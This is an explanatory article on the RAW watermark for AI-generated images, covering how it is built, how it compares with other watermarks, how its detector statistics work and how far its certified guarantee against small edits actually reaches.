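# RAW: a plug-and-play watermark for AI-generated images and what its guarantee covers

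## The problem RAW addresses

RAW (Robust, Agile plug-and-play Watermark) marks AI-generated images so that their owner can recognise them later. A watermark here is a nearly invisible signal in an image that a detector can pick up. RAW adds one learned pattern to finished images and trains a neural network classifier to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Xian, Wang and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Cisco Research posted the paper in early 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

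Invisible watermarks are in wide use. Google has put its own on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The European Union now requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images. The requirement applies from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market, according to the European Commission's page for the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

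### Alice, Bob and Cathy

Xian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story. Alice, who might be an artist, chooses one of the diffusion models (generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step) that Bob, a provider, offers online. She sends a prompt and Bob returns an image. Alice adds her watermark and publishes the result. Cathy changes the published image, perhaps by rotating and cropping it. Later, Alice finds an image and must decide whether it is hers.

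Alice has only the finished image and cannot inspect Bob's model or change how it generates images. She therefore needs a model-agnostic method, one that works on finished images whatever model produced them. The first version of *RAW* (Xian, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bob could also add the watermark, since he can run the same procedure on his own output.

Alice has three goals. Marked images should look almost the same as the originals (quality), she should be able to tell marked images from unmarked ones (identifiability), and the mark should survive changes to the image (robustness). Cathy wants to remove the watermark without altering the image much. This limit matters because she could otherwise destroy any watermark by painting the whole image white.

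Alice wants to detect her own images, not all AI-generated ones, so a picture that another customer ordered from Bob should come out as unmarked. The story also leaves out forgery, in which Cathy would put Alice's mark on an image that Alice did not make. Gowal and colleagues count forgery among the threats to a working system, and a method could meet all of Alice's goals without protecting her from it.

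### The rival watermarks

DwtDct and DwtDctSvd come from classical signal processing. They use a mathematical transform to rewrite the image as a sum of patterns, from broad patches of light and dark down to fine texture, then slightly change the strength of some patterns and transform the image back. The initials stand for discrete wavelet transform, discrete cosine transform and singular value decomposition, which factors a table of numbers. Xian and colleagues find such frequency-domain methods fragile under strong edits and deliberate attacks. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for this, at least for DwtDct. It tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and found that classical methods of this type decoded almost at random under most attacks harsher than mild JPEG compression.

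RivaGAN and StegaStamp each use a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes an image and a string of bits and produces a slightly altered image. The decoder takes an image and produces a string of bits, which the owner compares with the original string. The complaint about these methods is that they are slow, because every image has to pass through the encoder. Xian and colleagues quote a figure that RivaGAN takes more than 15 times as long as DwtDct.

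How much slow embedding matters depends on who adds the watermark. Google runs SynthID, itself an encoder-decoder system, on all its AI-generated imagery, so slow embedding doesn't prevent large-scale use. Gowal and colleagues also expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than embedding, as platforms check more and more of what people share, which would make a fast detector more useful than a fast encoder. Slow embedding is probably a bigger problem for an artist with an ordinary computer.

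Stable Signature and Tree-Ring add the watermark during generation. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) retrains the last stage of a diffusion model, which turns a compressed representation into pixels, so that every image it produces carries a fixed string. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Tree-Ring writes a ring-shaped pattern into the random noise the generator starts from, and its detector runs the generation backwards to recover that noise.

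Xian and colleagues grant that methods like these often strike a better balance between image quality and detection, but they object that each method depends on one model. Tree-Ring is tailored to particular samplers (the procedures that remove the noise), and it is unclear whether it would work with other common ones. Alice has only a finished image, so she can use neither method as designed. Gowal and colleagues chose to mark finished images for a related reason. A company with many generators would otherwise need many detectors.

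Anyone who obtains a generator's source code can disable a watermark that the code adds at the end. Fernandez and colleagues point out that with the open-source Stable Diffusion, this meant disabling a single line. This is a serious objection to adding watermarks this way if Bob marks the images and releases his code, but it does not apply to Alice, who publishes only marked images.

### Marks with and without a message

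The rivals also differ in how much a mark can carry. The message lengths below are those that Abud and colleagues list.

| Method | Where the mark goes | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| DwtDct, DwtDctSvd | Frequencies of the finished image | 100 bits |
| RivaGAN | Finished image, through an encoder network | 30 bits |
| StegaStamp | Finished image, through an encoder network | 100 bits |
| Stable Signature | Last stage of one generator | 48 bits |
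| Tree-Ring | Starting noise of one generator | Yes or no |
| RAW | Finished image, by adding a learned pattern | Yes or no |

*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) defines a zero-bit watermark as one whose detector checks only whether the mark is there. A multi-bit watermark hides a string that a decoder recovers bit by bit, and the string can identify someone. With Stable Signature, a provider can give each customer a copy of the generator with its own string. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that the provider could then identify the right customer among 100,000 for 98% of unedited images.

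RAW can only classify an image as "Alice's" or "not Alice's". A second artist needs a second pattern and a second classifier, and Xian and colleagues list having to train for millions of users as a limitation. However, longer messages make it harder to keep a mark both invisible and robust, a trade-off that Gowal and colleagues describe at length, and RAW avoids this added difficulty because its mark carries no message.

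### Scores, errors and image quality

RAW's detector gives each image a number from 0 to 1, the score, and calls the image watermarked if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose Alice tests it on ten images, five with her watermark and five clean:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Clean | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector misses the watermarked image that scored 0.40 and flags the clean image that scored 0.70 as watermarked, which is a false alarm. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are both one in five. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would give Alice no misses but two false alarms, while raising it to 0.75 would give her no false alarms but two misses.

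*RAW* uses "false positive" to mean a miss, while most researchers in the field use it to mean a false alarm. In textbook usage, a false positive means wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, the default that a statistical test abandons only on strong evidence. Xian and colleagues' null hypothesis is "Alice made this image", so their false positives are images she made that the test fails to recognize. Fernandez and colleagues start from the opposite default, that Alice's model did not make the image, so their false positives are false alarms. The two papers' "false positive rates" therefore measure different errors.

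AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate watermarked images from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random watermarked image scores above a random clean one. Alice's ten images make 25 pairs of one watermarked and one clean image, and the watermarked one scores higher in 22, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

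A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless. Gowal and colleagues found the measure too insensitive because they care only about thresholds with false alarm rates far below 1%. Fernandez and colleagues show why such low rates matter with the example of a platform that receives a billion images a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag ten million of them each day.

Two other numbers describe image quality. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a watermarked image with its own original, pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and MSE for the average squared difference,

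$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

in decibels, and higher means closer. If Alice's watermark shifted every pixel by 0.01, the PSNR would be 40; a shift of 0.1 would bring it down to 20.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, for example Alice's five watermarked pictures and a collection of photographs. A recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are, so a lower score means the sets are more alike. Five pictures would be far too few in practice; Abud and colleagues used 5,000. FID does not compare an image with its original, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone can see the mark. In *WARP*, five of the six watermarks built into generators had a slightly better FID than the same generator's unmarked output. Gowal and colleagues rely mainly on human raters to judge visibility.

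### The coin-flip assumption

Xian and colleagues have a further complaint about the bit-string methods, and it concerns statistics. To confirm by direct count that a detector raises one false alarm in a million, a researcher needs at least ten million clean images, by the estimate of Abud and colleagues. Many researchers therefore calculate the rate instead. Say Alice's message has *k* bits, and the detector calls an image hers if at least *t* of the decoded bits match. Assume that each bit decoded from a clean image is a fair coin flip, independent of the others. The false alarm rate is then the chance of at least *t* heads in *k* flips:

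$$\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=t}^{k}\binom{k}{i}$$

For ten bits and a threshold of nine matches, this rate is 11/1024, or about 1.1%. Longer messages give much lower rates. With 32 bits, a threshold of 27 matches keeps the rate below one in ten thousand, according to *VideoMarkBench* (2025).

But the bits a decoder reads from clean images are not guaranteed to be like fair coin flips. Some common feature of photographs may push a particular bit towards 1. If each of the ten bits matched Alice's message 60% of the time rather than 50%, the actual false alarm rate would be 4.6%, more than four times the calculated rate.

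Xian and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on self-supervised latent spaces as evidence that the assumption fails, but the clearest measurement is in *The Stable Signature*. There, Fernandez and colleagues found that one bit of their decoder came out as 1 for about 95% of clean images, and that the bits were correlated. They added a layer, fitted on clean images, that removes as much of the bias and correlation as it can. The most biased bit still averaged 0.68 afterwards, compared with 0.52 in a simulation with fair coin flips.

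So the assumption is still false after the repair, but the damage seems small. On 1.4 million clean photographs, the repaired decoder's measured false alarm rate matched the calculated one almost exactly, and at the very lowest rates the formula overestimated it. Abud and colleagues ran a similar check on the TrustMark watermark with 100,000 clean images. A statistical test rejected the coin-flip model, but detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate barely changed when they replaced the formula with a direct count.

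Both checks share a weakness because they used randomly drawn messages. *VideoMarkBench* gives the argument for doing so, which is that if Alice picks her message at random, each of its bits matches the decoded bit with probability one half, however biased the decoder is. That is correct, but the resulting false alarm rate is an average over all the messages Alice might have picked, and she uses only one. If clean images tend to decode to strings close to hers, her false alarm rate can be well above the average. Fernandez and colleagues averaged over ten messages, and Abud and colleagues drew a new one for each marked image, so neither result rules out a high rate for a particular message. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) states that the bits decoded from clean content must be independent of the expected message, a condition that data can support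 but not prove. Gowal and colleagues count false alarms on large sets of images instead of using the formula.

A yes-or-no watermark has no bits to compare, but its false alarm rate can sometimes still be calculated. In the zero-bit method of Fernandez and colleagues, a network turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, which defines a direction in space, and the detector checks whether that direction is close enough to a secret one chosen at random. The chance that a clean image passes follows from geometry. With that chance set at one in a million, the method raised one false alarm on 1,281,167 clean images. RAW has no equivalent calculation. Its theorem sets an upper limit on misses, whereas the coin-flip formula estimates false alarms.

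## How the pattern and the detector are made

Alice's watermark consists of two patterns, *u* and *v*, each the same size as the image. For a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, that means 786,432 numbers per pattern. If *X* is the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the marked image is

$$E(X) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(X) + c_1 v\big) + c_2 u$$

### The embedding formula

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. Alice adds $c_1 v$ to the numbers that describe those waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels. She then adds $c_2 u$ directly to the pixels and clips them, so any value above 1 becomes 1 and any value below 0 becomes 0.

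The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ control the strength of the two patterns. Xian and colleagues set both to 0.05 in their main experiments. Where *u* equals 1, the pixel gets brighter by 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The effect of $c_1$ on the pixels is harder to work out because it depends on how the program scales the transform. To make *v* less visible, Xian and colleagues restrict it to a circle of radius 150 in the table of frequencies. This idea comes from Tree-Ring, which uses a circle covering the low frequencies. If RAW's circle is in the same place, it contains about 27% of the frequencies of a 512 × 512 image.

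Xian and colleagues use a pattern in the frequency domain because such marks have a good record of surviving shifting and resizing. They add a second pattern in the pixels because they found that it withstands added noise better.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so before clipping the formula simplifies to

$$E(X) = X + c_1\mathcal{F}^{-1}(v) + c_2 u$$

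The inverse transform of *v* can have an imaginary part, which pixels cannot store, but the simplification still works if the program keeps only the real part. The last two terms do not contain *X*, so RAW adds the same pixel pattern to every image. If Cathy shifts the image, the whole pattern shifts with it, including the part from *v*. Some classical detectors benefit from the frequency domain because they measure the strengths of the waves, which a shift does not change. RAW's classifier takes pixels as input instead. Given enough range, *u* alone could produce any mark that *u* and *v* produce together, so adding *v* mostly changes how training searches for a good pattern.

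RAW is a content-independent watermark, meaning it adds the same pattern whatever the image shows. The only exception is clipping, which keeps pixel values from exceeding 1. A pixel at 0.98 that should gain 0.04 gains only 0.02, and a pure white area loses the brightening part of the pattern entirely. Using the same pattern makes RAW fast, but it also lets an attacker who collects enough marked images estimate the pattern.

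### Training the patterns and the classifier together

The classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. Xian and colleagues trained it on 500 images at a time from two sources. They made the first set by prompting Stable Diffusion with captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The second set came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 14 million Stable Diffusion images.

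Training starts with random numbers in *u* and *v*. Each image appears in a clean version, with label *Y* = 0, and a marked version, with label *Y* = 1. The classifier gives each a score *V*(*X*), and the cross-entropy loss measures how far the scores are from the labels:

$$\mathrm{BCE} = -\sum_{X}\Big[Y\log V(X) + (1-Y)\log\big(1-V(X)\big)\Big]$$

The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, evidently by mistake, since minimising that version would train the detector to give wrong answers. Among Alice's ten images from the previous section, the marked image that scored 0.95 would add 0.05 to the loss, the marked image that scored 0.40 would add 0.92, and the clean image that scored 0.70 would add 1.20.

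Alice also wants the classifier to recognise her mark after edits. Training therefore uses two altered copies of the whole set, $D_1$ and $D_2$, alongside the original set *D*:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(D) + \mathrm{BCE}(D_1) + \mathrm{BCE}(D_2)$$

The alterations are random cropping and flipping, and Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The noise also prepares the classifier for the smoothing that RAW's guarantee relies on. In an appendix, Xian and colleagues give the noise's standard deviation as 0.5, which would obscure most pictures. The appendix also gives $c_1$ and $c_2$ as 0.5 in one place, although the main experiments used 0.05, so the noise figure may be a misprint too.

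The program then alternates between two updates. Write θ for the classifier's weights, *w* for the two patterns together, and μ and ν for the step sizes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\,\nabla_\theta L \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w - \nu\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_w \mathrm{BCE}(D)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how fast the loss would rise if each number increased. The classifier's weights take ordinary gradient steps, so weights with larger gradients move further. The patterns take sign-only steps, in which every entry moves by the same amount and the gradient's sign sets only the direction. With a step size of 0.01, an entry with gradient 0.003 falls by 0.01, and one with gradient −2.1 rises by 0.01. Xian and colleagues justify this choice by noting that sign-based steps had worked well in earlier research that optimised images rather than network weights.

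The pattern update uses only the unaltered set. The published explanation is that making the altered copies may involve steps with no usable gradient. JPEG compression is the standard example, because it rounds numbers, so a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged.

That is a good reason in general, but it does not apply to the edits that Xian and colleagues list. Gradients pass through added noise, cropping and flipping, so they could have trained the patterns on edited copies as well. Instead, the classifier learns to find the mark after an edit, but the mark itself is not trained to survive edits. HiDDeN, an encoder-decoder watermark from 2018, trains both of its networks through simulated edits. Abud and colleagues credit a later method, MBRS, with solving the gradient problem for JPEG.

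It is also unclear which update rule produced the results. In the preprint, Xian and colleagues say the pattern update uses only the unaltered set, but their equation uses the full loss *L*. The published version corrects the equation, but the pseudocode in its appendix still uses the full loss.

### Which parts of the design matter

Xian and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. When they kept the random starting patterns fixed and trained only the classifier, training loss was higher and test accuracy clearly lower than with joint training. They also argue theoretically that joint training cannot make test accuracy worse. In practice, training the patterns too guarantees only that the best possible fit to the training images is at least as good. A network can fit 500 images closely and still do badly on new ones, so the experiment is better evidence than the theoretical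 argument.

Adding the pixel pattern *u* to the frequency pattern *v* considerably improved accuracy on noisy images. Some of that gain may come from a stronger watermark, since two patterns usually change the image more than one does. A comparison at equal PSNR would separate the effect of strength from the effect of the second pattern.

Other classifiers also worked. On unedited images, the AUROC was as follows.

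| Classifier | MS-COCO | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18 (main experiments) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Xian and colleagues attribute ResNet-34's advantage to its greater capacity to learn. Capacity alone doesn't explain the results, because ViT, a vision transformer, did worse than ResNet-18. Transformers tend to need a lot of training data, and 500 images is very little. The method also worked on images from two other generators, SDXL and BriXL, with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

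Alice may not have 500 images. Xian and colleagues report satisfactory detection with about 100 when training from scratch. They also took a pattern and classifier already trained on one dataset and fine-tuned them (continued the training) on a few images from another:

| New training images | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
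| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The figures for ten images are surprisingly low for a pair that already worked elsewhere. In the video test described below, a pair trained on MS-COCO reached 0.96 on material derived from DiffusionDB without fine-tuning. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but fine-tuning on so few images may well make the pair perform worse.

One appendix of the paper describes the ResNet-18 as pre-trained, but another describes the main experiments as training from scratch with random weights. The difference also affects how much data a fresh start needs, because a network that already recognises objects usually needs fewer examples to learn something new.

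### Speed

Xian and colleagues say RAW embeds watermarks about 30 times faster than the frequency-based methods and 200 times faster than the encoder-decoder methods. These ratios come from large batches. The table gives processor time in seconds, without a graphics card.

| Images in the batch | RAW | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 5.52 | 7.34 |
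| 100 | 0.51 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 116 | 134 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 24.5 | 60.1 | over 500 | over 500 |

RAW is 32 times as fast as DwtDct for 500 images but slightly slower for five. It seems to take a fixed third of a second or so, plus about a millisecond per image, whereas the other methods' times grow roughly in proportion to the number of images. If Alice restarts the program for each picture, she saves no time over DwtDct, though RAW is still about 16 times as fast as RivaGAN for five images. A provider such as Bob, who marks images in bulk, would get the full speedup.

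RAW's speed advantage over the neural methods depends on the hardware. Abud and colleagues, who did not test RAW, found that modern neural watermarks process images quickly but rely on graphics cards to do so. The gap would probably narrow on such a card, but RAW should keep some advantage because it has so little to compute. Xian and colleagues count two Fourier transforms and two additions per image. Even the transforms are unnecessary once training is over, because Alice could calculate the combined pattern once and add it to each image.

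None of these times include training or detection. Detection takes one pass through the classifier, or many passes if Alice uses the smoothed version that the guarantee requires.

### Image quality

RAW alters pixels more than most of its rivals. The last column below converts PSNR into the typical change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

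| Method | PSNR, MS-COCO | PSNR, DiffusionDB | SSIM, MS-COCO | Typical change, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 27.1 dB | 28.1 dB | 0.90 | 11 |
| RAW | 29.1 dB | 29.0 dB | 0.94 | 9 |
| RivaGAN | 36.4 dB | 38.5 dB | 0.96 | 4 |
| DwtDctSvd | 39.6 dB | 37.8 dB | 0.98 | 3 |

On MS-COCO, RAW's average squared error is about five times RivaGAN's and eleven times DwtDctSvd's, though Xian and colleagues write that these two methods keep image quality only "slightly better". To match RivaGAN's PSNR, Alice would have to cut $c_1$ and $c_2$ from 0.05 to about 0.022, which would make the mark harder to detect. The gap is wider still for newer methods. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports a PSNR of 42.89 dB for a watermark that carries 128 bits.

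Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed RAW's PSNR in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, measuring 28.83 dB on DiffusionDB, against 39.84 dB for RivaGAN and 37.59 dB for DwtDctSvd. They also used LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and is meant to track human perception better than PSNR does. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more similar, and RAW scored 0.028, between DwtDctSvd at 0.019 and RivaGAN at 0.036. RAW's mark may therefore be less conspicuous than its PSNR suggests. Xian and colleagues saw no notable differences in their own example images, but they did not report a test with human raters.

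Their main evidence on quality is FID, the comparison between two sets of images. On MS-COCO, the unmarked images had an FID of 24.12 and RAW's had 24.75, slightly better than RivaGAN's 24.87 and far better than StegaStamp's 42.31. On DiffusionDB, the figures changed between the preprint and the published paper:

| Method | FID, preprint | FID, published |
|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 4.63 | 3.12 |
| DwtDctSvd | 4.61 | 10.24 |
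| RivaGAN | 4.82 | 19.75 |
| RAW | 5.17 | 23.48 |

Xian and colleagues do not explain the change, and the CLIP scores beside these figures, which measure how well an image fits its prompt, stayed the same. The preprint's numbers support the claim that RAW's FID is similar to its rivals', but the published numbers do not, because they put RAW's FID at more than seven times DwtDct's. Until someone explains the difference, the DiffusionDB figures are poor evidence either way, and PSNR and LPIPS are more reliable.

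### Video

To mark a video, Alice adds the same pattern to every frame or, for example, to every third frame. The classifier checks each marked frame, and the combined results determine whether the video counts as hers. Xian and colleagues tested this with the pattern and classifier they had trained on MS-COCO. They used a video generator to animate images from DiffusionDB, so neither the pattern nor the classifier had been trained on the test material.

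On clips of 24 frames at 512 × 512 pixels, RAW reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for RivaGAN. Marking a clip took RAW 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and RivaGAN 8 to 12. Xian and colleagues call this about 60 times faster, which is the ratio of RivaGAN's slowest time to RAW's fastest. The midpoints of the two ranges give a factor of nearly 30. The test shows that a trained pattern and detector can work on new kinds of material without retraining. However, Xian and colleagues report no results for compressed video, and nearly all video shared online is compressed. An attacker can also get many copies of the same pattern from each clip.

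### One detector per user

Using RAW to identify which user made an image takes a lot of training, because each user needs a separate pattern and classifier. To reduce it, Xian and colleagues suggest finding an efficient way to fine-tune one user's pair into the next user's, and studying how many watermarks a single training session can handle.

Detection would also require a lot of computation, since a platform with a million users would have to run a million classifiers on every image of unknown origin. *Pixel Seal* (2025) uses a single network with 33.4 million weights to read its marks. Abud and colleagues list its message length as 256 bits, enough to give every user of any service a different string.

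False alarms would also add up. If 1,000 users each had a classifier that flagged one clean image in a thousand, independently of the others, a clean image would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one of them. Alice's classifier might also flag images with another artist's mark. It trains only on clean images and images with her own mark, so the loss never penalizes that mistake.

These drawbacks do not affect Alice if she only wants to recognise her own work, since she needs just one pattern and one classifier. They do not affect Bob either if he puts the same mark on everything his model produces and does not need to tell his customers apart.

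## What the guarantee proves

Xian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, RAW's detector misses at most a fraction α of Alice's watermarked images, even if Cathy has changed each one slightly. Alice chooses α, for example 1%.

### A limit on misses, not on false alarms

In a table comparing RAW with five other watermarks, Xian and colleagues credit only RAW with provable false positive rates under attack. This claim is easy to misread because "false positive" means a miss in *RAW*. The theorem sets no limit on false alarms, so it does not solve the problem they raise about the coin-flip formula.

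A detector that called every image watermarked would satisfy the theorem, because it would never miss a watermarked one. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover "true positive rates", by which they mean the share of clean images that the detector correctly calls unwatermarked.

The theorem is therefore most useful when the detector finds no watermark. If α is 1%, this happens for at most 1% of Alice's images, so it is decent evidence that an image is not hers. Alice usually wants to show that an image is hers, and for that she needs to know how often the detector finds a watermark in images that don't have one.

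The gap matters more as more people use the method, because false alarms add up across detectors. With 1,000 independent detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate, a clean image is almost certain to trigger at least one, and on average ten owners would wrongly claim it, even if every detector satisfies the theorem.

To limit false alarms, Alice would have to choose her threshold using the scores of clean images. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) does this for text with conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from the scores of known examples without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. It uses a set of watermarked examples to limit misses and a set of unwatermarked ones to limit false alarms. If a text's score fits both sets or neither, the detector reports "inconclusive". Alice could apply the same method to RAW's scores.

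Alice would still have to allow for the number of detectors. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 1% with 1,000 detectors, each would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Conformal prediction would then require at least 99,999 clean images per detector. Alice would also have to choose those images. She knows what her own pictures look like, but her detector could be run on any kind of clean image.

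A random secret key can avoid this difficulty because, as *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) explains, it can limit false alarms without assumptions about unwatermarked data. *Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into patches, checks whether each patch is brighter than a secret threshold, and compares the answers with a secret random pattern of yeses and noes. Any given unwatermarked image matches each entry with probability one half, so with 100 patches the chance of at least 65 matches is about 0.2%. As with randomly drawn messages, this figure is only an average, in this case over possible keys.

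*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) also relies on a key, which determines the signs of the numbers in a generator's starting noise. The method's false alarm rate provably stays at or below a limit chosen in advance. Alice can't use either method because both add the watermark during generation. A similar argument doesn't work for RAW's trained pattern.

### Deriving the threshold

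The first case has no attacker. Alice sets aside *n* watermarked images as a calibration set and scores them. Let $\hat F(t)$ be the fraction of these scores below *t*, and let $F(t)$ be the same fraction among all the watermarked images she might produce. If her threshold is τ, her true miss rate is $F(\tau)$, but she can only observe $\hat F(\tau)$.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two fractions differ by no more than ε at every value of *t*, where

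$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Alice therefore picks a threshold that misses a fraction α − ε of the calibration images. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, her true miss rate is at most α.

An attacker complicates this, because a tiny change to an image can move a neural network's score a long way. RAW deals with the problem by randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of the image. If *V* is the original score and *Z* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed score is

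$$\tilde V(X) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[V(X+Z)]\big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so an average of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2.

Smoothing works because two nearby images have almost the same noisy copies. Xian and colleagues use a known lemma to make this exact. If the Euclidean distance between two images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values) is γ, their smoothed scores differ by at most γ/σ. For example, if the classifier's average output for a marked image is 0.98, the smoothed score is 2.05. If Cathy changes the image by a distance of σ/2, the score cannot fall below 1.55, so the average output stays at 0.94 or higher.

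Now let *A* be any attack that moves each image by at most γ. For Cathy to push an image below τ, its score must have started below τ + γ/σ. So

$$P\big(\tilde V(A(X)) < \tau\big) \le F\!\left(\tau + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right) \le \hat F\!\left(\tau + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right) + \varepsilon$$

The right-hand side equals α if Alice chooses τ by the rule

$$\hat F\!\left(\tau + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right) = \alpha - \varepsilon$$

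She sets the threshold at the score below which a fraction α − ε of her calibration images fall, then lowers it by γ/σ to allow for the attack. The argument holds even if Cathy knows the pattern, the classifier and the threshold, because the lemma applies to every pair of images.

The preprint by Xian and colleagues has a minus sign before γ/σ, which the published version corrects to a plus sign. The minus sign would raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Suppose the calibration score is 1.00 and γ/σ is 0.02. The correct threshold is 0.98, so an image that scores 1.00 before an attack still passes after the worst possible one. With the minus sign, the threshold would be 1.02, and the same image would fail even without an attack.

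Alice could limit false alarms in the same way by calibrating on clean images. She would find the score that only a fraction α − ε of them reach, then set the threshold γ/σ above it. If the miss limit allows a threshold that high, one threshold can satisfy both limits. Otherwise, she has to relax one of them or accept inconclusive results.

### How many images it takes

The theorem applies only if α is larger than ε. With δ = 0.05 and 500 calibration images, ε is 0.061, so Alice could not guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. To guarantee at most 1%, she needs more than 18,444 calibration images, and for 0.5%, more than 73,777.

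Alice needs this many images mostly because the inequality controls the error at every possible threshold, although she uses only one. A simpler rule would set τ + γ/σ to the lowest calibration score. The true miss rate could then exceed α only if none of the *n* calibration images came from the lowest-scoring fraction α of Alice's images, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1%, 299 images bring this probability below 5%, so Alice would have the same kind of guarantee with about a sixtieth of the images.

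Ordinary split conformal prediction, which calibrates on examples kept out of training, needs even fewer examples. Delbianco and colleagues note that 99 are enough for a 1% limit. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 images, there is a 37% chance that Alice's own detector has a miss rate above 1%. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues with 500 examples and a 10% limit on misses, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points across calibration sets.

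The table compares the smallest calibration sets, with δ = 0.05 for the first two rules. The last column gives the miss rates Xian and colleagues measured, averaged over five runs.

| Limit α | Theorem's rule | Lowest-score rule | Split conformal | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 73,778 | 598 | 199 | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 | 99 | 0.0089 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 | 19 | 0.043 |
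| 0.1 | 185 | 29 | 9 | 0.095 |

All four measured rates are slightly below their limits, and Xian and colleagues present them as support for the theorem. But they do not report *n* or δ for this test in the published paper, so readers cannot check whether the theorem applied.

Judging by the measured miss rate, the test may not have followed the theorem's rule. The other experiments used 1,000 test images per dataset. If this test used 1,000 calibration images and δ = 0.05, ε would be 0.043, and at α = 10% the rule should produce a miss rate of about 5.7% or less. The measured rate was 9.5%. Xian and colleagues would have needed around 74,000 calibration images to get that close to the limit while following the rule. A threshold set without the ε correction would explain the result with far fewer images. The threshold was well calibrated, but the results are weak evidence for the theorem.

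When α is smaller than ε, the procedure in an appendix sets the threshold to the highest calibration score, with no guarantee. This must be a mistake. The detector accepts only images that reach the threshold, so with 500 calibration images it would miss about 500 in every 501 watermarked images. Using the lowest score would make sense, and it comes with a guarantee, as shown above.

The pseudocode in the same appendix appears to contain another slip, because it adds Alice's watermark to the image under test before scoring it. Anyone who followed that step literally would watermark every clean image and then detect the watermark. The proof scores the image without adding a watermark first.

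### How far the protection reaches

The certified radius γ is the largest change that the guarantee covers. Xian and colleagues tested the guarantee with γ = 0.001 and σ = 0.05. In an ordinary image file, the smallest edit changes one colour value by one level, a distance of 1/255, or about 0.004. This is about four times the radius, so the tested guarantee covers no edits to images in such files.

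| Change to a 512 × 512 colour image | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Radius in the test | 0.001 |
| One colour value changed by one level | 0.004 |
| Every colour value changed by one level | 3.5 |
| Removing RAW's watermark exactly | 31 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 44 |

The noise in the last row is one of the edits in the paper's robustness tests. Its distance is about 44,000 times the radius, so the theorem does not explain RAW's measured results on such edits. Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of geometric edits. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but can change most of the colour values.

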